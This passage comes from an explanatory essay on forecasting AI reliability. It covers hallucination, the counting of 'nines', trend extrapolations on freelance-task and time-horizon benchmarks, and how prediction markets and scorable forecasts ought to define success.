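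The type of research matters too. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Fast experiments will help a great deal if reliability mainly requires thousands of small fixes, as Karpathy's march of nines suggests, but less if it requires the kind of new idea that Marcus and LeCun have in mind. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

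### Why capability forecasts don't settle the question

A good record of forecasting AI's capabilities is a poor reason to trust someone's forecasts of its reliability, and the reverse is also true. Company leaders were only a little early about what AI would be able to do but years too early about hallucination. Marcus was wrong about mathematics, yet he would have won Hoffman's bet.

The measures can also improve at different speeds. In the Princeton study, agents' accuracy rose steadily over two years while their overall reliability improved only slightly. Even when researchers agree on a measure, their forecast depends on how they extend the trend. On the Remote Labor Index, the test of complete freelance projects, for example, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months.

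The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another way to measure this progress is to count nines. Failures fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a gain of only 0.22 of a nine. This table shows how long the agent would take to reach higher success rates if either trend continued.

| Success rate | If the odds keep multiplying at the same rate | If nines keep accumulating at the same rate |
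|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.6 years | 8.7 years |
| 99.9% | 2.4 years | 13.6 years |

Both columns start from the same two results. Neither column is a realistic forecast for this test, because clients disagree about what is acceptable and no freelancer would satisfy them 99.9% of the time. But an optimist and a pessimist could agree on every result so far and still differ by 11 years. Todd makes the related point that, at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He underestimated progress partly because he overlooked this.

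Time horizons allow a similar estimate. Suppose an agent completes 80% of three-hour tasks and has the same chance of failing in every minute. To complete 99.9% of them, it would need a time horizon about 220 times as long, or nearly eight doublings. That would take about four and a half years from April 2026 if the horizon doubled every seven months, the rate METR reported in early 2025, and a little over two years at twice that rate. The estimate fails if the remaining errors cluster on particular tasks, as METR's repeated runs suggest, because longer horizons might not help with those tasks.

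Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow, which may also make the trend harder for researchers to follow.

Forecasters can also misjudge what a job involves. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that this didn't happen because cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on one former student who interpreted scans all day and never talked to anyone. By 2026 regulators had approved around 100 AI systems for reading scans, but a system that reads scans as well as a doctor may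 still be unable to do the rest of the doctor's work.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania sees the same pattern across the economy. He argues that people who expected AI to improve quickly were right, but that it hasn't yet transformed daily life as others expected. Unreliability is one possible reason, because companies must keep staff to check the work of unreliable agents. Slow adoption and regulation could also be responsible, so the lack of disruption doesn't show how large the reliability gap is.

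### How to make a forecast that someone can score

Two prediction markets show how much depends on the wording. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, users traded on whether hallucinations would be a fixed problem by a certain date. In November 2025 they gave an 8% chance in Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, and in February 2026 they gave 40% in Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*

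The 40% is hard to interpret because the traders disagreed about what would count as fixed. The market's creator decided to judge complete products, including web search, instead of models alone. He first thought he would answer no if he could copy any suitable prompt and get a hallucination. After a trader objected that almost no system could pass, he considered accepting a reduction of 95% or more compared with GPT-4. Another suggestion was 99%. If GPT-4 gave false answers to 20% of everyday questions, the 95% standard would allow false answers to 1% of them, and the 99% standard 0.2%.

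One trader proposed a more exact standard, which would require a model to attempt more than half of the SimpleQA questions and get fewer than about 3% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon already comes close to this on AA-Omniscience, where it gets about 2% wrong and fully answers about half of the questions. But few people would say hallucination is fixed in a model that leaves the other half unanswered.

A forecast of human-level reliability also needs a measure of how reliable humans are. A reader of Marcus's newsletter quotes someone offering to bet any sum that hallucinations could fall to the "human-expert rate within months". To settle that bet, someone would first have to measure how often experts state falsehoods, and on which questions.

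State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. It predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model. This forecast sets a deadline and a size of improvement, and it tests whether agents can learn from their mistakes. But halving failures adds only 0.3 of a nine of reliability, and the result will mean little unless the company reports the starting rate. An agent that improved from 40% failures to 20% would satisfy the forecast but still fail too often to work alone.

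A forecaster could avoid most of these problems by specifying the task, the people the AI is compared with, and the judges. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2028, a commercially available AI assistant, allowed to search the web, will answer 10,000 questions that voters have put to election offices. It would give no more false answers than the offices' staff give to the same questions, and decline no more often. Election lawyers would grade all the answers without knowing who wrote them.

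The number of questions matters as much as the wording. On 10,000 questions, staff who are wrong 1% of the time will make about 100 errors and an assistant that is wrong 1.5% of the time will make about 150, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On only 200 questions, the staff would make about two errors and the assistant about three, so the assistant could easily make fewer errors by chance.
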